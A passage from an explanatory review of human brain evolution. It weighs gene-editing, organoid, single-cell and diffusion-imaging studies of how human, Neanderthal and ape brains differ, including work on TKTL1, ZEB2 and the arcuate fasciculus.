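The boldest claim about a single late change concerns *TKTL1*, a gene for a metabolic enzyme. At one position, the protein has the amino acid lysine in apes and archaic humans but arginine in most living people. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) put each version into embryonic mouse brains. Only the modern version increased the number of outer radial glia.

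Pinson and colleagues reported that mice with the modern version later produced more upper-layer neurons, and that ferrets given it developed larger folds. Disabling the gene in human fetal tissue reduced the number of outer radial glia, and organoids edited to have the archaic version had fewer of these cells and fewer neurons. The modern enzyme seems to help cells make fatty acids for their membranes, which outer radial glia need to grow their long fibres. Drugs that blocked fatty-acid production abolished the modern version's effect in mice.

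In human fetuses, *TKTL1* is more active in the developing frontal lobe than at the back of the brain. Pinson and colleagues concluded that modern humans produce more neurons than Neanderthals did, especially in the frontal lobe. Wieland Huttner, who supervised the work, said it was "tempting to speculate" that this improved cognitive abilities, according to Max Planck Neuroscience.

Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, objected that some living people also have the supposed Neanderthal version of TKTL1, and disputed that it explains any difference between brains. Pinson, Maricic, Zeberg and colleagues (2023) replied that this was already known, that only a small percentage of people have this version and they show no obvious abnormality, and that the experiments had shown an effect on the developing brain.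 They wrote that whether the adult brain differs is a separate question.

Zeberg and colleagues put the frequency of the ancestral version at about 0.03 per cent worldwide but around 32 per cent among the Khoe-San. At that frequency, at least one Khoe-San person in ten should have no modern version. Modern human cognition therefore does not depend on the change, whatever it does to outer radial glia. The change could still have a modest effect that other genes offset, and comparing brain scans of people with each version would test this better than another organoid experiment.

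### NOVA1, cell division and purines

NOVA1 is a protein that helps control which parts of an RNA neurons keep, including RNAs from genes involved in forming synapses. At one position in the protein, nearly all modern humans have an amino acid that archaic humans lacked. Schaefer and colleagues ranked protein changes by how long the modern-human region around each change was for the change's age. An unusually long region is a possible sign of selection, and *NOVA1* ranked in the top 5 per cent.

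In 2021, researchers reported that human organoids with the ancestral version of NOVA1 differed in shape, synaptic proteins and electrical activity. Gene editing often deletes part of the gene it is meant to change, however, and Zeberg and colleagues think that such deletions may have caused the differences. The differences would then be effects of having too little NOVA1, and would not be evidence about Neanderthals. At least four people in current databases have the ancestral version, so a study of living carriers may eventually help.

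In a 2025 experiment, mice given the human version of the gene made different calls, a result Song and colleagues note in linking the gene to speech. This result does not depend on the disputed organoids. But, as with the *FOXP2* mice, a change in calls does not establish an effect on language.

The best-supported late changes affect how stem cells divide. Before a dividing cell separates its chromosomes, it lines them up in a stage called metaphase. Two proteins that control the separation have amino-acid changes specific to modern humans, one in KIF18A and two in KNL1. Mice given all three changes had a longer metaphase in the stem cells of the developing cortex, and fewer chromosomes lagged behind when the cells divided. Human organoids with the ancestral versions had a shorter metaphase and, as Tynianskaia and Heide report, more lagging chromosomes. The shift was about as large as the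 difference between human and chimpanzee organoids.

Three amino acids may therefore account for most of one measurable difference between human and chimpanzee stem cells. But the difference is in how accurately the cells divide, and nobody knows whether it affects the adult brain. The modern version of *KNL1* is also one of the changes that some late Neanderthals acquired through interbreeding.

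*ADSL* encodes an enzyme that helps make purines, which cells need for DNA, RNA and much else. A change found in modern humans makes the enzyme less stable, so cells produce less purine. Human tissues contain less purine than those of other apes, and this one change explains much of the gap. The chemistry is unusually well understood, but its importance to the brain remains unclear. Zeberg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the consequences for the whole organism were unknown. They recommended looking for the rare people who have the ancestral enzyme, because a mouse given the human change still differs from humans in its other genes.

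### A few late additions, or a close relative?

These findings may mean that modern cognition needed only a few additions to a brain that was already large. The genomic regions specific to modern humans are rich in genes for neuron growth and synapses. When Schaefer and colleagues dated changes in pairs of genes that work together, the dates clustered around 600,000 and 200,000 years ago, which suggests that modern humans developed in stages. They warn, however, that selection against harmful mutations could also make genes for neurons stand out in this way and can make changes look younger than they are.

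The other interpretation is that Neanderthals were already close to us mentally, so the late changes mattered little. Evidence from interbreeding gives this some support. Schaefer and colleagues found that, at any given place in about half of the genome, at least one living person carries archaic DNA from interbreeding. Archaic DNA in any one of these places is therefore compatible with an ordinary modern human life, though no living person has more than a small share of it.

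The later success of modern humans does not require a better brain either. Massilani and colleagues estimate that Neanderthals in the Altai Mountains of Siberia lived in isolated populations of fewer than 50, and a small group has fewer people to invent things and pass them on. A late mutation that transformed the mind is also hard to reconcile with genetic estimates that put the oldest split among living populations at 100,000 years ago or more. An essential change that all people inherited must be at least that old, so it cannot by itself explain a burst of invention that came much later.

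Neanderthal brains were more elongated than ours, and Weiss and colleagues note that the proportions of their parts also differed, especially the cerebellum. But skull shape does not reveal how many neurons a region had or how they were connected. Equal brain size also does not prove that the same genetic changes produced it. If Tattersall and colleagues are right that brains grew larger independently in several human lineages, some changes unique to modern humans may have enlarged our brains, while different changes enlarged those of Neanderthals.

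Most of the cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees probably arose before the split from Neanderthals. Neanderthals had large brains and at least some of the duplicated genes that help build them, and no change since the split has been shown to be necessary for modern cognition. But the evidence about Neanderthal minds is indirect, and lists of fixed changes, which all living humans share, could miss a real difference. Zeberg and colleagues give the example of height. Selection can make a population taller by making many height-raising variants somewhat more common, without any of them reaching everyone.

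## Brain tissue grown from human and ape stem cells, 2016 to 2026

Much of the evidence on *TKTL1*, *NOVA1* and HARE5 comes from brain organoids, pea-sized pieces of developing brain tissue grown from stem cells. Fischer and colleagues also relied on them to study *ARHGAP11B*. Researchers can also use organoids to search more broadly, growing human and ape tissue side by side and looking for any differences rather than starting from a candidate gene.

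### Growing ape cortex in a dish

Researchers cannot get brain tissue from ape fetuses, for what Mareike Albert of TU Dresden calls good ethical reasons (*Was uns zum Menschen macht*, TU Dresden, 2026). Blood is easier to obtain, and vets have taken it from apes during check-ups at Leipzig Zoo and at Twycross Zoo in England. Biologists then turned some of the blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue.

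To make an organoid, researchers separate stem cells and let them clump into a ball, as Serious Science describes. They change the culture medium to steer the ball towards brain tissue, and use a gel to support it as it grows. The cells arrange themselves around fluid-filled cavities, as in the wall of an embryonic brain, and produce first progenitors and then neurons.

### Five more minutes of cell division

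Mora-Bermúdez, Badsha and colleagues (2016), in *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors during cerebral cortex*, grew organoids from two human, two chimpanzee and one orangutan cell line. After about 30 days, they filmed stem cells dividing at the inner surface of the tissue. Human cells took about five minutes longer than chimpanzee cells to line up their chromosomes and begin separating them, because metaphase, the stage when the chromosomes are already lined up, lasted 40 to 60 per cent longer. Cells in human fetal tissue were also slower than those in chimpanzee organoids, so growing the cells in a dish probably did not cause the delay.

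The difference appeared only in early brain tissue. The original stem cells and white blood cells did not show it, and by day 52 it was no longer statistically significant. In mice, stem cells about to make more stem cells spend longer in these stages than those about to make neurons, so the delay might mean that human stem cells copy themselves more often early on.

The modern human changes in *KIF18A* and *KNL1* seem to explain most of this delay. *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal* also reports that reversing them did not shorten metaphase in the stem cells from which the organoids grew, just as the delay between species is absent in those cells. But if those changes explain most of the delay, most Neanderthals would have had a metaphase closer to a chimpanzee's, and their brains were as large as ours. A longer metaphase is therefore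 unlikely to be a main cause of human brain size.

Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues expected stem cells in human and chimpanzee organoids to divide at different angles, but found that the angles were much the same. Adding the gene *NBPF14* to chimpanzee organoids did change the angle in an experiment by Eşiyok and colleagues. Human organoids have this gene naturally, so its natural effect may be weaker than its effect in the experiment, or may come at a later stage.

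Otherwise the two species' organoids were very similar. Of the genes that distinguished human stem cells from human neurons, 94 per cent did not differ in activity between the species. Among the stem cells, 297 genes were more active in humans and 283 in chimpanzees, so neither species stood out as the one that had changed. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues suggested that many small differences like these could have accumulated to make the two species' cortices different.

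### Slower neurons and 261 genes

In *Organoid single-cell genomic atlas uncovers human-specific features of brain development* (2019), Kanton, Boyle and colleagues followed human organoids from stem cells to neurons and compared them with chimpanzee and macaque organoids. The human neurons developed more slowly than the chimpanzee or macaque neurons. Gray Camp, one of the researchers, told Inside Science that the difference was especially large between humans and macaques.

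The work on mitochondria had not shown when this slowness evolved. Chimpanzees fall between macaques and humans in speed, which suggests that part of the slowing came after our split from chimpanzees, although chimpanzees could instead have sped up.

Kanton and colleagues also mapped which stretches of DNA were open to the proteins that control genes. The stretches that differed in openness between humans and chimpanzees tended to lie near genes whose activity had changed in humans, and near DNA changes found only in humans. This pattern links DNA changes to gene activity but doesn't show what effect that activity has. Camp's group planned to find out by swapping pieces of DNA between the species, as Silver's laboratory later did with HAR1984.

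Also in 2019, Alex Pollen, Arnold Kriegstein and colleagues in San Francisco published a comparison of organoids from many more donors, ten humans and eight chimpanzees. Braingeneers' *Chimpanzee 'mini-brains' hint at secrets of human evolution* (2020) reports that Kriegstein's group was among the first to grow human organoids from reprogrammed adult cells. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* reports that the team also compared human and macaque cortex and found 1,258 genes whose activity differed. The activity of 261 of these genes also differed between human and chimpanzee organoids.

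Because the macaque is the more distant relative, most of the 261 genes probably changed on the human line. Most of the other 997 genes probably changed on the macaque line or before humans and chimpanzees separated. Using real macaque and human tissue also helped exclude differences that arise only in a dish.

Two of the 261 genes, *INSR* and *ITGB8*, encode receptors that raise the activity of mTOR, a growth-signalling pathway, in human radial glia. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues had also found both genes more active in humans, though for *INSR* the difference appeared in neurons and not in stem cells.

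### A delayed change of shape

The 2016 and 2019 studies mostly examined tissue that was already making neurons. In *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier stage, the founder cells. They used two human cell lines, two gorilla lines and one chimpanzee line, and counted days from when they steered the cells towards brain tissue.

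Neuroepithelial cells, the first founder cells, are wide columns. Their inner end, which faces the cavity, narrows before they become radial glia. The whole conversion takes hours in mice but took days in the ape and human organoids, where the cells changed shape before they changed identity. The table gives the average area of a cell's inner end in one human and one gorilla line.

| Day | Human (square micrometres) | Gorilla (square micrometres) |
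|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Human cells on day 8 looked much like gorilla cells on day 5. Neither species had made neurons by day 5, so earlier neurogenesis in gorillas cannot explain the first differences in tissue shape.

On day 5, the largest cavity in a human organoid had about 3.3 times the surface area of a gorilla's and 2.6 times that of a chimpanzee's. Much of the difference came from wider human cells. Dividing the average cavity surface by the average area of the cell ends lining it gives roughly 5,500 cells for humans, 3,400 for gorillas and 5,500 for chimpanzees. By day 10, human cell ends were as narrow as gorilla ones, but human organoids still covered about twice the area, so they probably contained more cells.

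Faster cell division is a likely reason. Between days 3 and 5, human founder cells divided every 18.8 hours on average and gorilla cells every 22.1. The team's model predicted that this would give humans 1.9 times as many progenitors and neurons. If the cells simply kept doubling at these rates, humans would have 2^(*t*/18.8 − *t*/22.1) times as many after *t* hours, which is 1.3 over the two days of filming and reaches 1.9 only after about five days. The prediction therefore depends on how long the faster division lasts. It doesn't seem to last indefinitely, since Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues found that human progenitors divided slightly more slowly than chimpanzee progenitors at around day 52.

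### What altering ZEB2 did

To find what controls the change of shape, Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues measured gene activity in about 9,000 human and gorilla organoids at seven time points. Eight genes for transcription factors involved in cell shape differed between the two species in the timing of their activity. The team chose *ZEB2* because it was already known to loosen the junctions that hold cells together in a sheet. Its activity peaked on day 5 in gorilla organoids and on day 10 in human ones.

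Disabling one of the two copies of *ZEB2* in human cells gave organoids with larger, more elongated buds of founder tissue. These organoids had fewer intermediate progenitors at first but a normal number later, as expected from a delay. In the opposite experiment, the team added a *ZEB2* gene that a drug could switch on early.

| Organoids | Inner end of a cell, day 5 (square micrometres) | Organoid area, day 10 (square millimetres) |
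|---|---|---|
| Human, added *ZEB2* off | 9.6 | 0.20 |
| Human, added *ZEB2* on early | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| Gorilla | 4.5 | 0.09 |

Adding *ZEB2* early to human organoids removed nearly two-thirds of the difference in area between human and gorilla organoids. That is a large effect for one gene, but it doesn't show how much of the natural difference *ZEB2* causes. The added gene made human cells narrower than gorilla cells, so the dose was probably stronger than anything a gorilla embryo experiences.

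The team treated gorilla organoids with one of two molecules that act on processes *ZEB2* controls, but did not alter *ZEB2* itself in gorilla cells. BMP4, a signalling protein, increased the area of the cells' inner ends from 2.7 to 4.1 square micrometres. LPA, a fatty molecule that affects how cells constrict, increased it from 2.4 to 4.7, close to the 5.4 measured in human organoids in the same experiment. These results show that gorilla cells can take a more human shape, but not that they would then build a larger brain.

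Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues concluded that a fairly simple change in cell shape can have major consequences for brain evolution. A larger pool of founder cells would increase the numbers of all types of cortical neuron together, consistent with Herculano-Houzel's view of the human brain as an enlarged primate brain. The genetic cause may be less simple; *ZEB2* contains several human accelerated regions, but no experiment has shown which DNA changes delay its expression, or whether they lie near the gene. Reduced ZEB2 can also be harmful. People with only one working copy of the gene have Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which causes various defects of brain development.

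### Branching stem cells and a silenced chimpanzee gene

In October 2026, Theresa Schütze, Albert and colleagues published the comparison with chimpanzee and gorilla organoids that had singled out *FAM107A* and *CNGA3*. They found nearly 600 enhancers that were more active in human neural stem cells than in those of either ape. This is only a partial count of the changes because it leaves out enhancers that became weaker in humans.

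Many of the 600 regulate genes that affect whether a cell grows long, branched extensions. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterize neocortex evolution* showed that human outer radial glia need both *FAM107A* and *CNGA3* for their complex shape. According to TU Dresden, disabling one of the two also reduced the number of neurons. Earlier studies suggest this happens because stem cells with more branches pick up more signals from their surroundings and divide more often.

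Chimpanzees and gorillas also have both genes, so it would be more informative to give human organoids the ape versions of the enhancers and count the neurons.

In the other October study, Patricia Gerdes of Lund University and colleagues examined *LINC00662*, a gene whose RNA functions without coding for a protein. About four million years ago, a virus called PTERV1 infected the ancestors of chimpanzees and left some of its DNA in their genome. Cockerill (2026), in *Tiny Genetic Tweak From An Ancient Virus Might've Prevented Chimpanzees From Developing*, reports that one insertion of this viral DNA switches off *LINC00662* in chimpanzees. When Gerdes's team removed the insertion from chimpanzee stem cells, the gene became active again. When the team switched the gene off in human organoids, neurons matured less and grew fewer extensions.

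Humans may thus have kept an active gene that chimpanzees lost. Such a change counts as a difference between the species but not as one of the steps that produced human cognition.

Active *LINC00662* helps human neurons mature, yet human neurons mature more slowly than chimpanzee neurons overall, so other differences must outweigh its effect. Gerdes told Cockerill that no one had shown that removing the insertion transforms chimpanzee brain development, and that the effect of losing the gene could depend on the DNA around it.

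### Human and chimpanzee DNA in one cell

An enhancer or gene can be more active in human cells because its own DNA, or nearby DNA that controls it, has changed. It can also be more active because the cell around it differs, for instance by containing more of a transcription factor. One change in that factor could raise the activity of hundreds of enhancers whose own sequences never changed.

Biologists use fused cells to separate the effects of DNA changes in or near a gene from the effects of the gene's surroundings in the cell. They merge a human stem cell with a chimpanzee one in a dish, so that both genomes share a nucleus and the same proteins. They then use single-base differences to tell which species' copy of a gene each RNA came from. If the two copies differ in activity, the cause must be local, because their surroundings are the same. Suppose a gene is four times as active in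 human cells as in chimpanzee cells, but in fused cells the human copy is only twice as active as the chimpanzee copy. Local changes then account for a factor of two, and differences in surroundings account for the other factor of two.

The method also avoids the problem of human and chimpanzee cells maturing at different speeds, because both copies of a gene are in the same cell. Wang, Starr and Fraser (2023), in *Cell-type-specific cis-regulatory divergence in gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, grew six cell types from two fused lines, including motor neurons, heart muscle and liver progenitors. In each type, the human and chimpanzee copies of thousands of genes differed in activity. Many differed in only one type, as expected if enhancer changes usually have narrow effects. The human copy of *NTRK3*, a gene important in the developing nervous system, was more active than the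 chimpanzee copy in motor neurons but less active in cells of the retina.

Chance could produce many of these differences, but it should raise the expression of related genes about as often as it lowers it. If ten genes each had an even chance of shifting up or down, all ten would shift in the same direction about once in 512 tries. Wang and colleagues found coordinated shifts in dozens of motor-neuron genes involved in electrical firing, which suggests that selection acted on many genes at once.

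They also identified a HAR as the likely source of a species difference in the activity of *GAD1*, a gene that neurons need to make an inhibitory signalling chemical. The HAR lies beside the gene and is open in all six cell types, but only in motor neurons was the chimpanzee version more open and the chimpanzee copy of *GAD1* more active.

Motor neurons control muscles, so they are an indirect guide to the cortex. *Uncovering Gene Regulatory Differences between Human and Chimpanzee Neural Cells* applied the method to neural progenitors and excitatory neurons, the cells most relevant to the cortex. The researchers dampened candidate stretches of DNA, measured how the cells responded, and identified local changes affecting *FOS*, *TNIK*, *FOSL2* and *MAZ* that influence neurogenesis or the maturation of neurons. They did not find a single controlling gene in these cells either.

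### Few donors, stressed cells and no behaviour

Researchers now regard organoids as useful but incomplete. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) reports that organoids have improved greatly since 2013. They can now include immune cells and supporting cells, and researchers can fuse organoids of different brain regions to imitate circuits. According to the article, the main remaining problems are immaturity, inconsistency and the lack of blood vessels, without which cells in the middle starve and die.

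Inconsistency matters most when there are few donors. Kanton and colleagues found that the mix of brain regions varied between cell lines, although gene activity within a region was largely reproducible. In four of Wang's six cell types, samples grouped by fused line rather than by species. Measuring hundreds of cells from one line gives a precise average for that line but little information about the species.

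If cell lines varied at random and the species did not differ, a study with two human and two chimpanzee lines would still find both human lines highest one time in six. The chance that all the human lines would come out highest is one in ten with the two human and three ape lines of the *ZEB2* study, and one in 43,758 with Pollen's ten human and eight chimpanzee lines. These probabilities do not account for the size of the gap between species, which was wide in the *ZEB2* study, but they show that two lines can establish little on their own.

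Comparisons of timing have a further weakness. Chimpanzee cells progressed faster than the others before Benito-Kwiecinski's team steered them towards brain tissue, so the team started that step two days early. A chimpanzee organoid on "day 5" was therefore two days younger than a human one on "day 5". Gorilla organoids followed the human schedule, so they give a cleaner comparison. The Transmitter's *Hasty stem cells highlight limits with cortical organoids* (2026) reports that some radial glia make neurons earlier in mouse organoids than in real mouse embryos. Researchers have no equivalent check for chimpanzee organoids.

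Cells in a dish are also under stress. *Organoids Don’t Accurately Model Human Brain Development*, by Kwon, describes a 2020 study from Kriegstein's laboratory suggesting that this stress keeps organoids from developing like real tissue. The laboratory's comparison with chimpanzees came a year earlier. *Not ‘brains in a dish’*, from the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute, reports that organoids also lacked the normal organization of brain circuits. If stress affects both species' cells equally, its effects should largely cancel out in a comparison, but human and chimpanzee cells may respond to it differently.

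Neurons in organoids rarely reach the size or electrical properties of those in a brain, and the six layers of the cortex remain hard to reproduce, according to The Transmitter. Growing organoids for longer helps to some extent. Cottier's *'Mini brains' kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* describes human organoids that went on maturing for years. Transplanting organoids into young rodents can help them mature further, and Cottier's *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* reports that human grafts formed active circuits with mouse brains.

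Comparing human and chimpanzee grafts in the same kind of host could show whether the early differences lead to different connections. It could not show whether those connections support language or planning, because a graft in a mouse can affect only the mouse's behavior. Organoids in a dish could not show this either, because they have no senses or body to learn with.

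## Cell types and connections compared, 2017 to 2026

Researchers compare postmortem adult tissue and scan whole brains to see how human and ape brains differ once they are fully wired, which organoids cannot show. If the human brain is an enlarged ape brain, it should have the same kinds of cells in similar proportions, and its size should explain any new wiring. Features that extra growth cannot explain would suggest that it is built differently.

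### Sorting a brain into cell types

Researchers can identify a cell's type from its active genes. To measure gene activity in thousands of cells at once, they extract the nuclei from frozen tissue and label the RNA from each nucleus with its own tag. Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we've seen yet* compares this tag to a tiny barcode. The researchers sequence all the RNA together and use the tags to match each piece to its nucleus. A program then groups nuclei with similar gene activity into types.

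The number of cell types depends on how finely the clustering program divides the cells. Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, sorted cells from the human temporal cortex into 24 broad classes or 151 narrow clusters. Chimpanzees had 109 narrow clusters, but the extra 42 in humans are poor evidence of greater diversity, because the team sampled one layer of the human cortex more heavily and a program finds more clusters when it has more cells.

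### Nearly the same cells

Three studies compared different parts of the cortex. The table shows how many types each found in all its species.

| Region | Species | Nuclei | Types shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex (2022) | human, chimpanzee, macaque, marmoset | over 600,000 | 109 of 114 |
| Middle temporal gyrus, a language area (2023) | the same four and gorilla | over 570,000 | 57 |
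| Posterior cingulate cortex (2023) | human, chimpanzee, macaque | 148,540 | 22 types of neuron |

*Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, by Ma and colleagues, reported five cell types that some primate species lacked. Only one was unique to humans, a type of microglia, the brain's immune cells. Andre Sousa, one of the researchers, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2022) that most of the cells were very similar across species.

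Jorstad's team found neuron types in almost the same proportions in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, whereas marmosets had up to five times as many neurons of three classes. Von Economo neurons, large cells that may help the brain pick out important events, also occur in great apes and macaques, according to *The prefrontal cortex*. These results fit the idea that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, and they make it unlikely that human cognition depends on a new type of cortical neuron, though all three studies could have missed a very rare type.

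### Different gene activity in shared cells

Some genes differ in activity between species, even in the shared cell types. In each of the 57 types, Jorstad and colleagues looked for genes whose activity in humans differed from that in all four other primates. They found from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 such genes per type, or 1 to 8 per cent of the genes active in it. The typical change was fourfold. Many of these genes affect how neurons connect and signal. But the other primates had hundreds of changes of their own, and Song and colleagues expect most human-specific changes in gene activity to be neutral.

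Between 15 and 40 per cent of the human-specific genes lay near HARs or deletions of conserved DNA. This suggests a link, but genes with unusual activity in other primates also tended to lie near these regions.

The number of altered genes is a poor guide to the number of mutations. For example, *PTPRG*, which helps organize synapses, is less active in humans than in the other primates in four cell types. The human version of a nearby HAR is a weaker enhancer, and one changed base removes a site where the transcription factor TWIST1 could bind. TWIST1 is active mainly in one of the four types, a deep-layer neuron, so Jorstad and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms lowered *PTPRG* activity in the other three. It may therefore have taken several mutations to produce the human activity pattern of this one gene.

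The studies disagree about whether human neurons changed unusually fast. In the temporal cortex, chimpanzee neurons were closer to gorilla neurons than to human neurons in gene activity, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Jorstad and colleagues inferred that neurons had changed faster on the human line. But *Molecular features driving cellular complexity of human brain evolution* (Caglayan, Ayhan and colleagues, 2023) found similar rates of change on the human and chimpanzee lines in most types of posterior cingulate neuron. The two teams studied different regions and measured change differently, so it is not yet well established that neurons generally changed faster in humans.

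Results for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, need more caution. Neurons leak RNA when researchers break up tissue, and some of it ends up in the data from glia. Caglayan's team removed this contamination from its own data and found signs that the amount of contamination in the prefrontal study differed between species. Jorstad's team counted 1,189 genes with altered activity in human astrocytes, a type of glia, compared with 787 in chimpanzees and 617 in gorillas. The human list includes *SLC17A7*, which excitatory neurons use to package their signalling chemical, so some of the human excess may also come from leaked RNA.

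### Dopamine, FOXP2 and myelin

Some inhibitory neurons in the human cortex make tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to produce dopamine. Macaques and marmosets also have cortical neurons with this enzyme, but researchers had not found it in the cortex of chimpanzees or gorillas. The newer studies found that chimpanzees and gorillas still have the matching cell type, but these cells do not switch on the gene for the enzyme.

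If the common ancestor of all these primates used the gene in this cell type, the pattern requires at least two changes. Either the gene switched off separately in gorillas and chimpanzees, or it switched off in their common ancestor with humans and later switched back on in humans. The effect on cognition could be small, because the cells make up only 1 to 3 per cent of their class of inhibitory neurons in humans, and Jorstad and colleagues note that most of the cortex's dopamine comes from deeper parts of the brain.

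Two studies also found differences in the activity of *FOXP2*, beyond its two amino-acid changes. Caglayan's team found it more active in humans in two of 14 types of excitatory neuron in the posterior cingulate cortex, and confirmed in tissue slices that one of those types had more of its RNA. *Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* reports that only humans express it in microglia. Neither study shows what the extra activity does.

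The clearest difference in cell proportions is in oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin. Humans had a larger share of immature oligodendrocytes and a smaller share of mature ones than chimpanzees and macaques. Caglayan and colleagues confirmed this by counting labelled cells in tissue from two cortical regions, but did not find the same pattern in the caudate nucleus or in part of the hippocampus. All the donors were well into adulthood, so late human myelination alone does not explain the difference. The team suggests that the difference could keep human circuits more adaptable, but has not tested this.

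### Thousands of switches and 125 genes

Adult tissue shows which genes are active in the mature brain but not how genes built it. Infant ape tissue is so rare that *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, a 2026 study of the infant prefrontal cortex, included samples from only two infant chimpanzees. To study earlier stages, researchers again used stem cells.

In 2025, Vangelisti, Chong and colleagues compared neural stem cells grown from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and macaques (*3D Epigenome Evolution Underlies Divergent Gene Regulatory Programs in Primate Neural Development*). They found 6,936 stretches of DNA that were more open in the human cells, but only 125 genes that were more active in human cells than in those of all three other species.

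Many of the open stretches may do little. When the team checked 80 of them against an earlier reporter assay, 31 worked as enhancers. If those 80 were typical, about 2,700 of the 6,936 would be enhancers, still far more than the number of genes with increased activity. The roughly 600 enhancers in *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* came from a stricter comparison, which included only stretches that were also open in fetal tissue.

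Genes that are more active in humans usually touched several of the newly open stretches, whereas unchanged genes usually touched one. Vangelisti and colleagues infer that several enhancers may have to change together to raise a gene's activity noticeably. Few of the newly open stretches overlapped HARs, so the HAR lists omit most of the regulatory differences between these species.

### Association cortex

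The association areas of the cortex are the most likely to differ in wiring. They combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or controlling muscles, and they include much of the prefrontal, temporal and parietal cortex.

Whether the human prefrontal cortex has grown more than the rest of the brain depends on the measure. *Development of prefrontal cortex* reports that the human frontal lobe is about three times the size of a great ape's, but so is the human brain as a whole. In 2018, Chad Donahue, David Van Essen and colleagues reported that the prefrontal cortex's share of cortical grey matter was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, the ratio was 1.7. Herculano-Houzel had found that the prefrontal cortex has the same share of neurons across primates. These results can all be right if human prefrontal neurons have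 more or longer connections, which take up space without adding neurons.

The number of separate prefrontal areas also rises with brain size, from 26 in marmosets to 35 in macaques and 45 in humans, according to *Developmental dynamics of marmoset prefrontal cortical SST and PV interneuron networks*. Without a figure for chimpanzees, we can't tell how many of the ten extra areas in humans compared with macaques are unique to the human line.

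### What scans of wiring can and cannot show

The best way to trace a connection is to inject a dye into a living brain, which researchers do not do to people or chimpanzees. They use diffusion imaging instead. Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, and a scanner can measure the main direction of movement in each small cube of tissue. A program then joins these directions into likely paths.

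The method can map large bundles throughout a brain, including one preserved after death. It cannot show single axons or synapses, or which way signals travel. A cube of tissue a millimetre or two across contains a very large number of axons, and where bundles cross or touch, the program can follow the wrong one. In 2017, Klaus Maier-Hein and colleagues tested 96 reconstructions of a simulated brain with 25 known bundles. Most reconstructions included at least part of about 90 per cent of the real bundles, but contained more false bundles than true ones.

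Brain size adds a further bias, because at equal resolution a thin bundle is easier to miss in a chimpanzee brain than in a human one. A human brain is about 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so it is about 1.5 times as long in each direction. Imaging a chimpanzee brain in 1.5-millimetre cubes therefore blurs it about as much as imaging a human brain in 2.2-millimetre cubes.

### The arcuate fasciculus

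This bias matters for the arcuate fasciculus, a curved bundle of nerve fibers that connects language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues reported that in humans it has a large branch extending into the temporal lobe, beyond the areas that process sound. This branch was much smaller or missing in chimpanzees and macaques, so it looked like a candidate for new wiring that made language possible.

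Later scans suggest that the difference is more one of degree. Fabien Balezeau, Christopher Petkov and colleagues found in 2020 that monkeys and chimpanzees have a related pathway from auditory areas, which suggests that the bundle is much older than language. In 2025, Yannick Becker and colleagues used high-resolution scans of preserved brains from wild and captive chimpanzees and found that the branch into the middle temporal gyrus exists in chimpanzees too, but is weaker than in humans. The route is therefore not new in humans, although strengthening it could still have mattered a great deal.

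In 2019, Dirk Jan Ardesch, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used scans of 57 humans and 20 chimpanzees to compare the whole wiring network in the two species. They divided each cortex into matching areas and recorded which pairs the reconstructed bundles joined. Connections between association areas were more central in the human network, meaning that more of the shortest routes between other areas ran through them. The connections found only in humans mostly joined temporal, parietal and lower frontal areas, including areas used for language.

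The prominence of association areas is a more reliable finding than the connections reported only in humans, because it depends on the whole network. A connection that seems to be missing in chimpanzees may exist but be too thin to detect, as happened with the arcuate branch.

### Larger neurons with unusual membranes

Vanderhaeghen and Polleux report that human pyramidal neurons have longer and more branched dendrites than those of chimpanzees, macaques and mice. They also report that each human neuron has twice as many synapses as a chimpanzee neuron. If so, the human cortex, with 2.2 to 2.7 times as many neurons, has four to five times as many synapses as the chimpanzee cortex. The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory synapses appears to be old, because it is about nine to one on pyramidal neurons in both humans and rats.

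Long dendrites change how a neuron handles signals. In human deep-layer neurons, a signal that starts far out on a dendrite has less effect on the cell body than it does in rodents. Distant branches may therefore process their inputs more independently, which could let one neuron do more processing.

The cell membrane may also be unusual. A membrane's voltage takes roughly τ = *RC* to change, where *R* is the membrane's resistance and *C* is its capacitance, the charge it stores per unit of voltage. In 2016, Guy Eyal, Idan Segev and colleagues estimated that upper-layer human neurons have about half the usual capacitance per unit of area. With the same resistance, their voltage would change twice as fast, which would partly make up for their size.

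In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues compared ten mammals and found stronger evidence that human neurons are more than enlarged versions of other animals' neurons. In the other nine species, larger deep-layer neurons let predictably more current through certain channels in each patch of membrane. Human neurons let through much less than their size would predict.

The ten species did not include chimpanzees, so the unusual membranes could have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines split. Living human neurons come from tissue that surgeons remove, often to treat epilepsy or tumours, and researchers have no similar supply from apes.

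### Did size rewire the brain?

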